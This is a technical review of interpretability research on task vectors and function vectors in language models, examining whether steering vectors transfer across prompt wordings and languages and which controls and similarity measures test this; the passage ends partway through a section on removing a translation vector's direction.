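The analysis doesn't measure whether the model uses what a head represents. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that removing heads it calls repetition heads lowered the model's accuracy on English multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Their removal did not worsen the concept representation, measured as the correlation between the two formats' similarity matrices, averaged over 73 heads in later layers. Removing random heads damaged the concept representation more than removing the repetition heads did. So, by this measure, a model can keep its representation of a concept intact while losing some of its ability to do the task.

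### Does similarity predict transfer?

If similar vectors had similar effects, researchers could compare a French and an English vector without injecting either. Nadaf (2026) tested this in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, using prompts that word the same task differently, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". The prompts were all in English, so the results are about the measures, not about whether languages share task vectors.

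The study covers 12 tasks with eight wordings each, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each wording, Nadaf averaged the last-token state over 15 prompts with demonstrations and subtracted the average over the same prompts without them. Nadaf then inserted the resulting task vector into prompts with each of the seven other wordings, for a total of 4,032 ordered pairs of wordings across the six models.

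Many of the vectors transferred well. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors reached 73.8 per cent accuracy on their own wording and 74.4 per cent on the other wordings. But cosine similarity did not predict which transfers would succeed. When Nadaf pooled the tasks, the correlation between similarity and accuracy ranged from −0.20 to +0.13 across the six models. The task a pair belongs to explains 40 to 58 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and adding the cosine explains at most 1.1 percentage points more. An earlier study by Nadaf found a correlation of −0.57, but it used only three tasks, two of which barely worked.

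In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, the correlation changes sign. Over all tasks it is −0.187, while the average correlation within a task is +0.139. This pattern, known as Simpson's paradox, can arise whenever groups differ in their averages, as these invented figures show:

| Task | Similarity of the pair | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.0 |
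| B | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Within each task, the more similar pair transfers better. Across all four pairs, however, the correlation between similarity and transfer is about −0.9, because task B's vectors are similar but hardly work. In the real data, spelling a word backwards seems most like task B. A single direction accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in its vectors, averaged over models, which was the highest share of any task. Yet in Mistral those vectors reached less than 4 per cent accuracy even on their own wording. So a study that mixes tasks could report that similar vectors transfer worse, even if they transfer better within most tasks.

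High similarity did not guarantee transfer either. Depending on the model, 35 to 78 per cent of pairs with a cosine above 0.80 had a transfer accuracy below 40 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the number of pairs implies that they include every layer, and injecting a vector into a late layer tends to fail however good the vector is.

Vectors for one task are often fairly similar to begin with, so the low correlations may mean only that small differences among them matter little. They don't show that a vector pointing in a completely different direction would work as well.

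A vector's performance on the prompt wording it came from did predict transfer, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. The same may well hold between languages, so if a French vector fails in English prompts, the first thing to check is whether it works in French ones.

### Similar sentiment vectors in eleven languages

Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) make a comparison across languages in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*. They wanted to make a model continue a neutral sentence, such as one about turning on a computer, in a positive or negative tone. They computed each vector by subtracting the model's mean activation on negative words from its mean activation on positive words. These are not task vectors, because they come from word lists instead of demonstrations.

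The vectors for different languages were nearly parallel in all three models tested. One reason may be that the word lists are translations of a single English list. The researchers also injected the English vector into prompts in 11 languages and counted a success when the continuation had the intended sentiment and was still in the language of the prompt. Javanese shows how little the cosine reveals (the last four columns are in per cent):

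| Model | Cosine, English and Javanese | Success in English | Success in Javanese | Intended sentiment, Javanese prompts | Continuation in Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.983 | 95.0 | 37.8 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.912 | 44.5 | 10.2 | 30.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.968 | 66.4 | 4.7 | 34.0 | 29.9 |

Llama has a much higher cosine than Qwen but less than half Qwen's success rate in Javanese. The last two columns partly explain this. On Javanese prompts, Llama produced the intended sentiment 34 per cent of the time, but most of its continuations were not in Javanese. Transfer therefore looks moderate if only sentiment is scored, but almost absent if the continuation must also be in Javanese.

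Laurent and colleagues attribute part of the problem to vector length. In Gemma, a vector built from all 11 languages is about 5,000 long, while the Javanese one is about 2,000. They suspect that an oversized vector pushes the model's state beyond its normal range for Javanese, so it loses the language. The English vector often produced incoherent text when they injected it at full strength, which fits this explanation. The models' weak command of Javanese is another likely cause, and the comparison can't separate the two.

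The injection does more than disturb the model. On Hausa prompts in Gemma, injecting selected entries of the vector built from all the languages succeeded 56 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead chose the same number of entries at random in the same layers, success fell to 16 per cent. This control matches the number of entries but not necessarily the length of the added vector, so it is slightly weaker than it looks.

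### What remains when the shared part is removed

Comparing directions can be more informative if researchers split a vector into parts and inject each part separately. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. Their vectors also come from contrasting texts, not from demonstrations. Each is the mean activation on figurative sentences minus the mean on plain image captions in the same language. They injected the vector while a model continued a caption, and another model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

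In the cross-language tests, the vector came from one language and the prompt and continuation were in another. Across 408 combinations of model, languages and figure of speech, the average rate rose from 12.1 to 20.4 per cent. Most of the gain came from metaphor, which rose by 17.2 percentage points, while sarcasm rose by only 1.0. After correction for multiple testing, the rate rose significantly in 233 combinations and fell significantly in 6.

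To find out where the effect comes from, Liu and colleagues averaged the vectors of the other languages and rescaled the result to length 1. If $m$ is this shared direction and $v$ is the target language's own vector, also of length 1, then what remains of $v$ without its component along $m$ is

$$r = v - (v \cdot m)\, m$$

They rescaled $r$ as well, so a weaker effect cannot be the result of a shorter vector. These are the rates for Qwen3 8B, in per cent:

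| Language of the prompt | No injection | Own vector $v$ | Shared direction $m$ | Remainder $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 19.5 |

For English, the shared direction does better than English's own vector, and the remainder of that vector does nothing useful. For Chinese and Italian, the remainder retains most of the effect. Across all four models, the remainder did worse than the language's own vector in all 24 averages, so the shared direction contributes. But in 52 of the 88 more detailed cases, the remainder still gave a higher rate than no injection, so different languages' vectors can work partly through different directions.

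However, a shared direction need not be specific to metaphor or idiom. In the worked example, the average over languages would contain $c$ as well as $t$. The vectors contrast figurative sentences with captions, so they could all contain whatever distinguishes expressive writing from a caption. Liu and colleagues tested this with English and Chinese prompts by averaging vectors for the wrong figures of speech. For example, they used a direction made from idiom, irony and sarcasm to try to produce metaphors. The rate was 16.1 per cent without injection, 25.3 per cent with the right category and 22.8 per cent with the wrong ones. The wrong categories therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that the right one did. In Llama and Ministral, the right and wrong categories performed about equally.

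Random vectors of the same strength mostly left the rate close to its level without injection. Researchers using only this control would have concluded that the directions carry metaphor or idiom across languages, when much of what they carry seems to be a more general tendency.

A small follow-up makes it less likely that the difference between captions and figurative texts explains the metaphor results. The researchers built metaphor vectors from 50 sentence pairs in each language. Each pair matched a metaphor, such as "His words were daggers to her heart", with a literal sentence that meant nearly the same thing. In Qwen3 8B, the vector made from Chinese pairs raised the rate of metaphors in English continuations from 30 to 83 per cent. This test did not include the wrong-category control, so the vector might still promote figurative language in general.

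### A vector that does the wrong task

A transfer score can also mislead when the vector performs a different task that gives some of the same answers. This happened in experiments on Llama 3.2 3B, where the task was to move a month forward by $k$ months, so that for $k = 3$ the answer to "March" is "June". The experimenters used the method of Todd and colleagues to make a separate vector for each $k$ from 0 to 11. They did this with demonstrations drawn from all 12 months and again with demonstrations drawn from smaller sets.

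The vectors from the smaller sets passed three standard checks. The model could do the task from the demonstrations, even for months that did not appear in them. Vectors from two separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Even for the worst set, injecting the vectors into prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy from 8 to 26 per cent.

But those vectors mostly made the model name a month next to the one in the query, whatever $k$ was. In the worst case, with demonstrations only from September to December, about 95 per cent of the answers were neighbouring months. This didn't show in the average accuracy because a neighbouring month is correct for shifts of 1 and 11, and nearly correct for a shift of 0. A model that got only those three shifts right would score 3/12, or 25 per cent.

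To expose the substitution, the experimenters left out those three shifts and subtracted the share of answers that were neighbouring months from the share that were correct. A score of +1 means that every answer produced with the vectors was correct, and −1 means that every answer was a neighbouring month.

| Months in the demonstrations | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with demonstrations, hardest shift | Score of the injected vectors |
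|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The experimenters attribute the failure to the number of distinct months in each prompt. When a few months recur, the demonstrations are easier to follow, but the resulting vector doesn't clearly specify the task. None of the 672 combinations of layer and strength they tried made the failed vectors work. The four sets that failed also consist of consecutive months, which could itself have favoured neighbouring answers. The result comes from one model and one kind of task.

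The same fault could make a comparison between languages look successful. If English and French prompts both used a small set of words, their vectors might be almost parallel and replace each other perfectly while both encoded some simpler task. Experimenters already have the model's answers, so it takes little extra work to look at the wrong ones and check whether another rule would explain them.

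### Controls for a claim about languages

Suppose that a French antonym vector raises the accuracy of an English prompt without demonstrations. The most useful comparison is with a French vector for another task, such as naming capitals, extracted and injected in the same way. Both vectors come from prompts with the same format and language, so if the capitals vector raises antonym accuracy just as much, little of the gain comes from antonym information. The similarity between these two French vectors, 0.85 in the worked example, is the baseline for judging other similarity scores. An English antonym vector is also a useful comparison because it shows how much improvement is possible when the language does not change.

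A random vector, by contrast, shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the answers. It must have the same length as the real vector and be inserted at the same layer and position. Liu and colleagues averaged the results of three random vectors for each case to reduce the effect of any unusual draw. Random data can still give a misleading threshold when a test depends on how real vectors are arranged. In the month experiments, some thresholds from random data were about 150 times lower than those from real vectors with shuffled labels, and one was 100 times higher. Shuffling the labels keeps the features that all the vectors share, so it usually gives a fairer threshold.

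Claims about shared attention heads need a chance level as well. If a researcher picks the top $k$ of $N$ heads in each language and the choices are unrelated, the expected number in common is

$$\frac{k^2}{N}$$

Two random sets of 10 from GPT-J's 448 heads would share 0.22 heads on average, and would share two or more only about 2 per cent of the time. Two random sets of 100 from the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B would share about two. Chance overlap is too easy to beat, because the influential heads sit mostly in the middle layers. If only 150 of GPT-J's heads were realistic candidates, the expected overlap would triple to 0.67. The overlap between two different tasks in English is probably a stricter standard.

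## Do task vectors fall into categories, and do the categories match between languages?

Hendel and colleagues sorted their 18 tasks into four categories: algorithmic (operations on letters), translation, linguistic, and factual knowledge. If a model arranges its task vectors by category, the vector for antonyms should be closer to the vector for plurals than to the vector for capital cities. English and French could have the same arrangement even if no English vector matched its French counterpart.

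### Clusters by task and by category

Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B and plotted all 900 in two dimensions with t-SNE. Each task forms its own cluster. A second version of the plot is coloured by category instead of task, and from this they conclude that tasks of the same category lie close together. All but two of the tasks have English words, letters or names as input, so the plot concerns a single language.

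A t-SNE plot is better evidence for the clusters than for their positions. The method converts distances between vectors into probabilities that they are neighbours, then searches for a two-dimensional layout that roughly preserves each vector's neighbours. It sets the distance scale separately for each vector, so a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size. It also puts much more weight on keeping neighbours together than on preserving large distances, so the gap between two clusters is a poor guide to their real distance, and a second run may place them elsewhere.

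The same researchers also made histograms of the real distances. For each task, one histogram covers the distances among its own vectors, and the other covers those from its vectors to the vectors of other tasks. Vectors for the same task are closer, which confirms the clusters by task. But the second histogram mixes tasks from the same category with tasks from different ones. Testing for categories would require comparing the 33 pairs of tasks that share a category with the 120 pairs that don't.

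Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because all six algorithmic tasks use single letters. Their vectors might be close together just because the prompts look alike. Similar answers could also bring the vectors closer, since a task vector often favours the kind of word the answers contain.

In a 2025 paper, Opiełka and colleagues found a case in which concept vectors grouped more by material than by task. They gave Llama 3.1 70B sequences in which a star marks one position and the answer is the item just before or after the star. They also used familiar lists, such as weekdays. The vectors grouped by whether the prompts contained letters or words, or by the order of a familiar list, rather than by whether the task was "previous" or "next".

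### Twelve tasks in five categories

Nadaf predicted, before running any experiments, how accurate the vectors for each of 12 tasks would be, and expected two whole categories to fail. These are the predictions and the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, on prompts with the wording that each vector came from:

| Category | Task | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Antonyms | 45–60 | 74 |
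| Lexical | Synonyms | 20–40 | 36 |
| Lexical | Word to its category | 25–45 | 9 |
| Factual | Country to capital | 40–65 | 67 |
| Factual | English to Spanish | 25–50 | 83 |
| Factual | Object to colour | 30–55 | 36 |
| Grammatical | Past tense | 35–55 | 89 |
| Grammatical | Plural | 30–50 | 85 |
| Characters | Capitalise | 0–5 | 41 |
| Characters | First letter | 5–20 | 36 |
| Characters | Reverse the word | 0–8 | 10 or less |
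| Compositional | Reverse the sentiment | 0–5 | 10 or less |

Two of the three character tasks worked, contrary to the prediction. The first-letter vector reached 36 to 78 per cent across all six models. Capitalisation reached 41 to 87 per cent in Llama and Gemma but at most 9 per cent in Mistral. Reversing a word mostly failed, as expected. The grammatical tasks did far better than predicted, reaching at least 82 per cent in every model.

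A task's category poorly predicted how well its vector worked. In one model, scores on the three lexical tasks ranged from 9 to 74 per cent. The lowest-scoring task, naming the category a word belongs to, reached 90 per cent in the base version of Gemma 2 9B. Nadaf concludes that category predicts success only "as a proxy for model competence". Vectors worked best on tasks the model could already do to some extent without demonstrations or a vector, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model.

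A task's category did not predict transfer to other wordings either. Among the three factual tasks in the base version of Llama, accuracy fell by 3 points for capitals and 18 for Spanish translation, but rose slightly for colours. Nadaf attributes the drop for Spanish to a few wordings that produced weak vectors.

These results show how well vectors work, not where they lie relative to each other. The same is true of the category averages in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, where vectors reached 85 per cent on algorithmic tasks and 63 per cent on factual ones without demonstrations. Nadaf measured similarity only between vectors for the same task, so the study does not show how the vectors for its 12 tasks are arranged.

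Researchers choose how to categorize tasks. Nadaf treats English-to-Spanish translation as a factual task, but Hendel and colleagues give translation its own category. A comparison between languages can avoid choosing categories by using the similarity between every pair of tasks.

### What doubt about the task does to a vector

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, define a task vector $\theta_k$ as the model's average state on task $k$ minus its average state over all tasks. The vectors for a set of tasks therefore sum to zero. In small transformers trained on artificial data, the researchers found that the state at a given point in a prompt is roughly

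$$h \approx \mu + \sum_k \beta_k\,\theta_k + \nu$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\nu$ depends on the current token. The weights $\beta_k$ are never negative and sum to 1. They closely follow the probability of each task given what the prompt has shown so far.

Yan and colleagues then looked for this pattern in 12 pretrained models, using word tasks such as antonyms and English-to-French translation. The vectors for three tasks form a triangle, and with more demonstrations, the state moves towards the corner for the right task. They did not intervene in the pretrained models, so these results are observational. The triangle also doesn't show that tasks fall into categories, because any three points not in a line form one.

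If ordinary task vectors behave this way, though, uncertainty about the task could distort a map. Suppose that the vectors for antonyms, synonyms and capitals form a triangle with equal sides, so that any two have a cosine of −0.5. If a model gives antonyms a weight of 0.6 and each alternative 0.2, its state apart from $\mu$ and $\nu$ is

$$0.6\,\theta_1 + 0.2\,\theta_2 + 0.2\,\theta_3 = 0.4\,\theta_1$$

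because the three vectors sum to zero. The result is shorter than the antonym vector but has the same direction. If instead all the doubt concerns synonyms, with weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the cosine with the synonym vector rises from −0.5 to 0.19. So if a model confuses antonyms with synonyms more often in Swahili than in English, the two tasks will look closer together in Swahili even if the corners of the triangle are the same in both languages.

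### Comparing the maps of two languages

To compare languages, a researcher would extract vectors for the same tasks in each language, using the same prompt layout, number of demonstrations and layer. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) provides a method for comparing the vectors, although it studies word meanings in 81 languages, not tasks. Within each language, it subtracts the average vector from every vector and computes the cosine distance between each pair of words. It then compares two languages by correlating the ranks of these distances.

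With tasks in place of words, and similarities in place of distances, the score is

$$\rho = \text{Spearman}\big(u(S^{\text{en}}),\, u(S^{\text{fr}})\big)$$

where $S^{\text{en}}$ and $S^{\text{fr}}$ are the two task-by-task similarity matrices and $u$ lists the entries above the diagonal. This is representational similarity analysis with a second language's matrix as the pattern to match.

Here is an example with four tasks and invented vectors of two numbers each. The vectors in each language already sum to zero.

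| Task | English vector | French vector | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 0 |
| Synonyms | (1, 2) | (−2, 2) | 0.32 |
| Country to capital | (−1, −3) | (3, −1) | 0 |
| Country to currency | (−3, 0) | (0, −4) | 0 |

By direct comparison, the languages share almost nothing. The similarities within each language look quite different:

| Pair of tasks | English | French | Rank in English | Rank in French |
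|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms and synonyms | 0.71 | 0.89 | 6 | 6 |
| Capitals and currencies | 0.32 | 0.32 | 5 | 5 |
| Synonyms and currencies | −0.45 | −0.71 | 4 | 3 |
| Antonyms and capitals | −0.60 | −0.60 | 3 | 4 |
| Antonyms and currencies | −0.95 | −0.95 | 2 | 1 |
| Synonyms and capitals | −0.99 | −0.89 | 1 | 2 |

Four pairs differ by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4. For six pairs this gives

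$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6\,(6^2 - 1)} = 0.89$$

For the permutation test, the researcher shuffles the names of the four French tasks, which have 24 possible orders. Four of these orders, including the correct one, score at least 0.89, so the probability of scoring this well by chance is one in six. One of the wrong orders, which swaps antonyms with synonyms and capitals with currencies, scores a perfect 1.

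All four of these orders keep the two word relations together and the two facts about countries together. The high correlation therefore comes from the division into two groups and doesn't show that French antonyms match English antonyms in particular. A set of 12 tasks would be much more informative, with 66 pairs and about 479 million orders. The researcher could also shuffle names only within each category to test whether the match goes beyond the categories.

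Two further checks seem worthwhile. The first is to split the English prompts in half and compare the two English maps, which would show how high a score to expect when the language does not change. The second is to test whether the maps match because of the words alone, which might happen because the antonym and synonym prompts use ordinary words in either language, while the others use country names. Vectors made from the same prompts with scrambled answers would contain the effect of the words but little of the task. If the match reflects the tasks, maps from the intact prompts should match better between languages than maps from the scrambled ones.

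### The same map in different directions

In the example, the French vectors are roughly the English ones turned through 90 degrees. A rotation $R$ changes directions but preserves lengths and angles:

$$(Ra) \cdot (Rb) = a \cdot b$$

Rotating all of a language's vectors together therefore doesn't change the similarities between them, so the method is useful for comparing representations that have no common coordinates. For example, *Novel Aficionados and Doppelgängers* (2021) uses it to compare word vectors from two parts of a novel, and finds that the arrangement of proper names changes more between the parts than the arrangement of common nouns does.

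It also means that matching maps don't guarantee transfer. In the example, adding the French antonym vector to an English prompt would move the model's state at right angles to the English antonym vector. To use the French vector in English, a researcher would have to estimate the rotation from other tasks and undo it. With only a dozen tasks and thousands of dimensions, a rotation that fits those tasks exists whenever the two maps agree, so the researcher would also need to test it on tasks left out of the estimate.

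Two models can process a task in similar ways without sharing vectors. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". It found largely the same kinds of attention heads, doing the same jobs, in the English-only GPT-2 and in a Chinese-only model of the same design. Because the two models were trained separately, there is no reason to expect their vectors to point in the same directions.

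A multilingual model uses the same weights for all its languages, so a large rotation between their task vectors seems less likely, though nobody appears to have tested this. Zhang and colleagues compared which heads are active for different tasks and languages in BLOOM 560M, a multilingual model. The pattern for a task in English had a correlation of 0.72 with the pattern for the same task in Chinese and 0.48 with the pattern for a different task in English, so by this measure the task matters more than the language.

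### Tasks that some languages lack

No study has measured which categories of task vector match between languages, but the languages themselves give some grounds for prediction.

| Task | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | hot → cold | chaud → froid | 热 → 冷 |
| Country to capital | France → Paris | France → Paris | 法国 → 巴黎 |
| Plural | cat → cats | chat → chats | 猫 → 猫 |
| Past tense | walk → walked | marche → marchait | 走 → 走 |
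| Upper case | a → A | a → A | – |

Task vectors for antonyms and capital cities should match best between languages, because every language has words for opposites and names for cities. However, English and French often spell a capital's name the same way, which alone could make their vectors for that task similar. Comparing English with Chinese would be a stricter test, because Chinese uses a different script.

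The plural and past-tense tasks depend on each language's grammar. Chinese does not change the verb for the past tense and leaves most nouns unchanged in the plural, so both tasks amount to copying the input. (Chinese can mark a completed action with the particle 了, but this is not a past tense.) If the Chinese vectors for these tasks lay close to the vector for copying, the maps would differ between languages, as they should, because the model would be doing different things.

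Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2 0.5B prompts of the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", with the same sentences in Chinese. They found that an attention head that copies the verb was often active in both languages, while another that promotes past-tense forms was often active only in English. The model's top prediction was correct for 58 per cent of the English prompts but only 26 per cent of the Chinese ones, so weaker performance in Chinese may explain part of the difference.

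Letter tasks depend on the script. Chinese, Arabic and Hindi have no upper case, and Chinese has no alphabet in which to find the next letter. Tokenization can change a task even when both languages have a version of it. An English word is often a single token, so the model must have learned the word's spelling to name its first letter. If a Chinese word is split into one token per character, the model only needs to copy the first token to give the first character.

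Translation raises a different problem because it always involves two languages. The French counterpart of English-to-French translation could be French-to-English, which changes the answer language, or French-to-Spanish, which adds a third language. It would be safest to compute the main correlation from tasks that work the same way in both languages and to report the grammar, letter and translation tasks separately.

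### The nearest evidence

No published study appears to have extracted a full set of task vectors separately in each of several languages and compared the results. The other 2026 studies cover too few tasks to show how different tasks are arranged. Laiyk and colleagues use only translation, and Xue and colleagues use only emotion classification.

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) examines the relations among many language vectors, which shift a model towards a particular language, rather than among task vectors. On average over 12 languages, the score was 65.9 with a language's own vector, 63.6 with that of the nearest language, 62.1 with that of the farthest, and 62.4 with random vectors of the same length. A plot that mixed tasks and languages could therefore show clusters of related languages, which would not be evidence about categories of tasks.

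The 2025 paper by Opiełka and colleagues comes closer to testing whether the categories match between languages. For open-ended prompts, the function vectors for antonyms formed one group across languages, and those for naming a word's category formed another. But the second language was French for antonyms and Spanish for categories, so the paper can't show whether either language separates the two relations the way English does.

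The 2026 paper by Opiełka and colleagues has the most suitable data, with seven relations in English and French. They use the similarities between vectors to find out whether prompts group by relation or by format, which is a different question from whether the relations resemble one another in the same way in both languages. Seven relations give 21 pairs in each language, enough for a first comparison without new experiments.

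## Does a translation vector made for one target language work for others?

In an April 2026 study, Laiyk and colleagues kept the source words in English and varied only the answer language. For example, the answer to the prompt "eggs, oeufs; good, bon; sugar, sucre; loan" is "prêt". They made one function vector from English-French prompts, one from English-German and one from English-Spanish, using ten attention heads for each. They had between 4,705 and 5,200 word pairs available per language.

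They then injected each vector while the model read one of 120 new English words, and checked how this affected the word's translations into ten languages. These were French, German and Spanish, plus seven languages in which no answers had been used to make any of the vectors: Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi.

Two of the three models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, were trained mainly on English text. The third, Tiny Aya, has 3.35 billion parameters and was trained on 70 languages (Salamanca, Üstün and colleagues, 2026, *Tiny Aya*).

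The test prompt doesn't name an answer language. For each English word, the model produces a single set of next-token probabilities, and the researchers look up all ten translations in it. A good result therefore means that the translations became more likely together. The test doesn't show whether the model would answer in Hindi when asked for Hindi.

Such a result has at least two possible explanations. The vector may represent the task of translating without specifying the target language. Or it may only make foreign words related to the source word more likely, including the correct translations.

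The way the method selects heads gives some reason to expect a vector made for French to work for other target languages. The scrambled prompts contain the same French answers as the intact ones, in the wrong order, so they already show that the answers are French. Patching in a head that only signals "French" should therefore help little, and the high-scoring heads should be those that help match an answer to its question. But averaging over prompts with only French answers may still leave some information about French in the vector.

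### Change in rank

Laiyk and colleagues measure how far a translation moves up the model's list of candidates. If $y$ is the first token of the correct translation, then

$$\Delta\text{rank}(y) = \text{rank}_{\text{without}}(y) - \text{rank}_{\text{with}}(y)$$

where rank 1 is the most probable token. If "prêt" is in 400th place without the vector and in 15th place with it, the change in rank is +385. The model would still not answer "prêt", because 14 other tokens are more probable.

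The average change was positive for all ten languages with each of the three vectors, and the gains were largest in a similar band of middle layers. Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese gained the most, partly because their translations ranked far lower than the others before the injection and had more places to climb. A Spanish word already near the top can gain only a few places, even if it reaches first.

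The large gains are also the easiest to produce without any translation. Suppose a model has 1,000 Hindi tokens, all ranked around 20,000th. If a vector lifted them all above every other token, their average rank would become about 500, a gain of about 19,500 places. The correct Hindi translation would rise this far on average, even though the vector had done nothing to distinguish it from other Hindi words. One could control for this by subtracting the gain of unrelated Hindi words from the gain of the correct one.

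Counting only the first token makes the problem worse for some words. In Tiny Aya, the tokens that gained most for "shoes" include six single Hindi letters, one of which is ज, the first letter of the Hindi translation, जूते. If the model's tokenizer splits the word after that letter, a general rise in Hindi letters would count as progress towards the translation.

### The words that become more likely

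Laiyk and colleagues also list the tokens whose probability rose most for particular words. These lists are better evidence of translation than the average ranks. For "fridge", Gemma's list includes "refrigerador", "réfrigérateur", "Kühlschrank" and the Chinese 冰箱. It also includes the beginnings of the Danish, Norwegian and Hungarian words, although the study covered none of those languages. A general preference for foreign words would not raise the probability of so many words for the same object.

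But English words rise too. The top word in each of the appendix's eight lists for Gemma is English or is spelled the same way in English. In six lists, it is the source word itself. In the other two, it is "refrigerator" for "fridge" and "laptop" for "notebook".

The list for "spoon" shows why it matters which words rise:

| Candidate | If the vector means "translate" | If it favours related foreign words | Among Gemma's top gains? |
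|---|---|---|---|
| "cuchara", Spanish for spoon | Rises | Rises | Yes |
| "tenedor", Spanish for fork | Little change | Rises | No |
| "fork" | Little change | Little change | Yes |

The complete foreign words in this list all mean "spoon", as the first explanation predicts. But the English words include "ladle", "shovel", "teaspoon" and "fork", which neither explanation predicts.

Tiny Aya's lists fit the second explanation better. For "spinach", they include the Korean words for "green" and "leaf", and for "homework", the French word "travail", which means work in general. For "restaurant", a Hindi word for food gained the most. The researchers picked these few examples to illustrate the effect, so we can't tell from them how often each kind of word rises.

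The English words may rise in rank because every demonstration has a one-word answer. Without demonstrations, a model may respond to "spoon" with the start of a sentence. A vector that encodes "reply with a single word close in meaning" would raise "spoon", "ladle" and "cuchara" together. An antonym vector might have some of the same effect, because antonym prompts also have one-word answers related to the query. To test this, a researcher could inject an antonym vector and measure the ranks of the same translations. The April version of the study compares the translation vector with no vector.

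The two explanations are also more similar than they seem. Todd and colleagues found that a vector that matched GPT-J's English-to-French vector only in which output words it favoured did nearly as well as the original. The model already represents the meaning of the word it has just read, so pushing it towards French vocabulary may be nearly enough to make it produce the right French word. A vector that pushes it towards the vocabularies of several languages could work in the same way for each of them.

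That earlier vector did favour French, though. GPT-J kept writing in French after the injection, and function vectors from French antonym prompts also made French words more likely. The translation vectors of Laiyk and colleagues may have a similar bias. A gain for Hindi from the French vector shows that the vector's effect isn't limited to French, but not that it affects all languages equally. Showing that would require French words to gain no more from the French vector than from the German one.

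### The same heads in each direction

To explain why one vector helps with many languages, Laiyk and colleagues compared the sets of ten attention heads chosen for French, German and Spanish. Depending on the model, six to eight heads were in all three sets.

This is far above chance. For three random sets of $k$ heads out of $N$, the expected overlap is

$$N \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^3 = \frac{k^3}{N^2}$$

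Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads, according to Adler, Byers and Crovella's *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, which has the same architecture as the base model, has 672, according to *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025). *Tiny Aya Base*, a page by the cloud company Vultr, lists 36 layers of 16 heads for Tiny Aya, which makes 576.

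| Model | Heads | Expected in two random sets of ten | Expected in three random sets of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 208 | 0.48 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Tiny Aya | 576 | 0.17 | 0.003 |

The overlap between different tasks is a stricter comparison, though. Adler and colleagues applied the method of Todd and colleagues to Gemma 2 2B for six tasks, including antonyms, capitals, the past tense, currencies and translation. The same head ranked first for all six, and six other heads kept recurring. All seven were in the top ten for three of the tasks, including translation and currencies. Those three tasks therefore share at least seven of their top ten heads in Gemma, about as many as three directions of translation do.

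GPT-J behaves similarly. Todd and colleagues chose ten heads from an average over many tasks. When Adler and colleagues selected ten heads for antonyms alone, seven were among those ten, and when they did the same for capitals, eight were. The antonym and capital sets therefore share at least five heads, since $7 + 8 - 10 = 5$.

The overlap between French, German and Spanish may therefore have little to do with translation specifically. Showing that it does would require the three translation directions to share more heads with one another than with the antonym or capital tasks, and in Gemma they could share only slightly more.

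Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap by another method. Their prompts contain no demonstrations and name the answer language, as in "English: cloud - 中文:", where 中文 means "Chinese". They replaced the language name with "Nothing", so that the prompt no longer called for translation. They then looked for heads whose output on the altered prompt changed the score of the correct word by more than 1 per cent. Fewer than 5 per cent of the heads in Llama 2 7B did.

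Two language pairs with a common source or target language shared more than 60 per cent of these heads, and the two directions of one pair, such as Chinese to English and English to Chinese, shared more than 70 per cent. Unlike the English-only prompts, this study also varies the source language. Switching off the important heads sharply reduced the accuracy of English-to-Chinese translation, while switching off random heads changed it by no more than 2 per cent. But the study doesn't compare the important heads with those for other tasks, so some of them may again be general ones. One of the three types of head that Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe attends mostly to neighbouring tokens, which is useful for many tasks.

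### Removing the vector's direction

To test whether the model relies on the translation vector's direction when nothing is injected, Laiyk and colleagues removed that direction from the residual stream at one layer, using the same subtraction that Liu and colleagues applied to their vectors. For example, if the stream at a token is $(3, 4)$ and the translation vector points along $(1, 0)$, the subtraction leaves $(0, 4)$.

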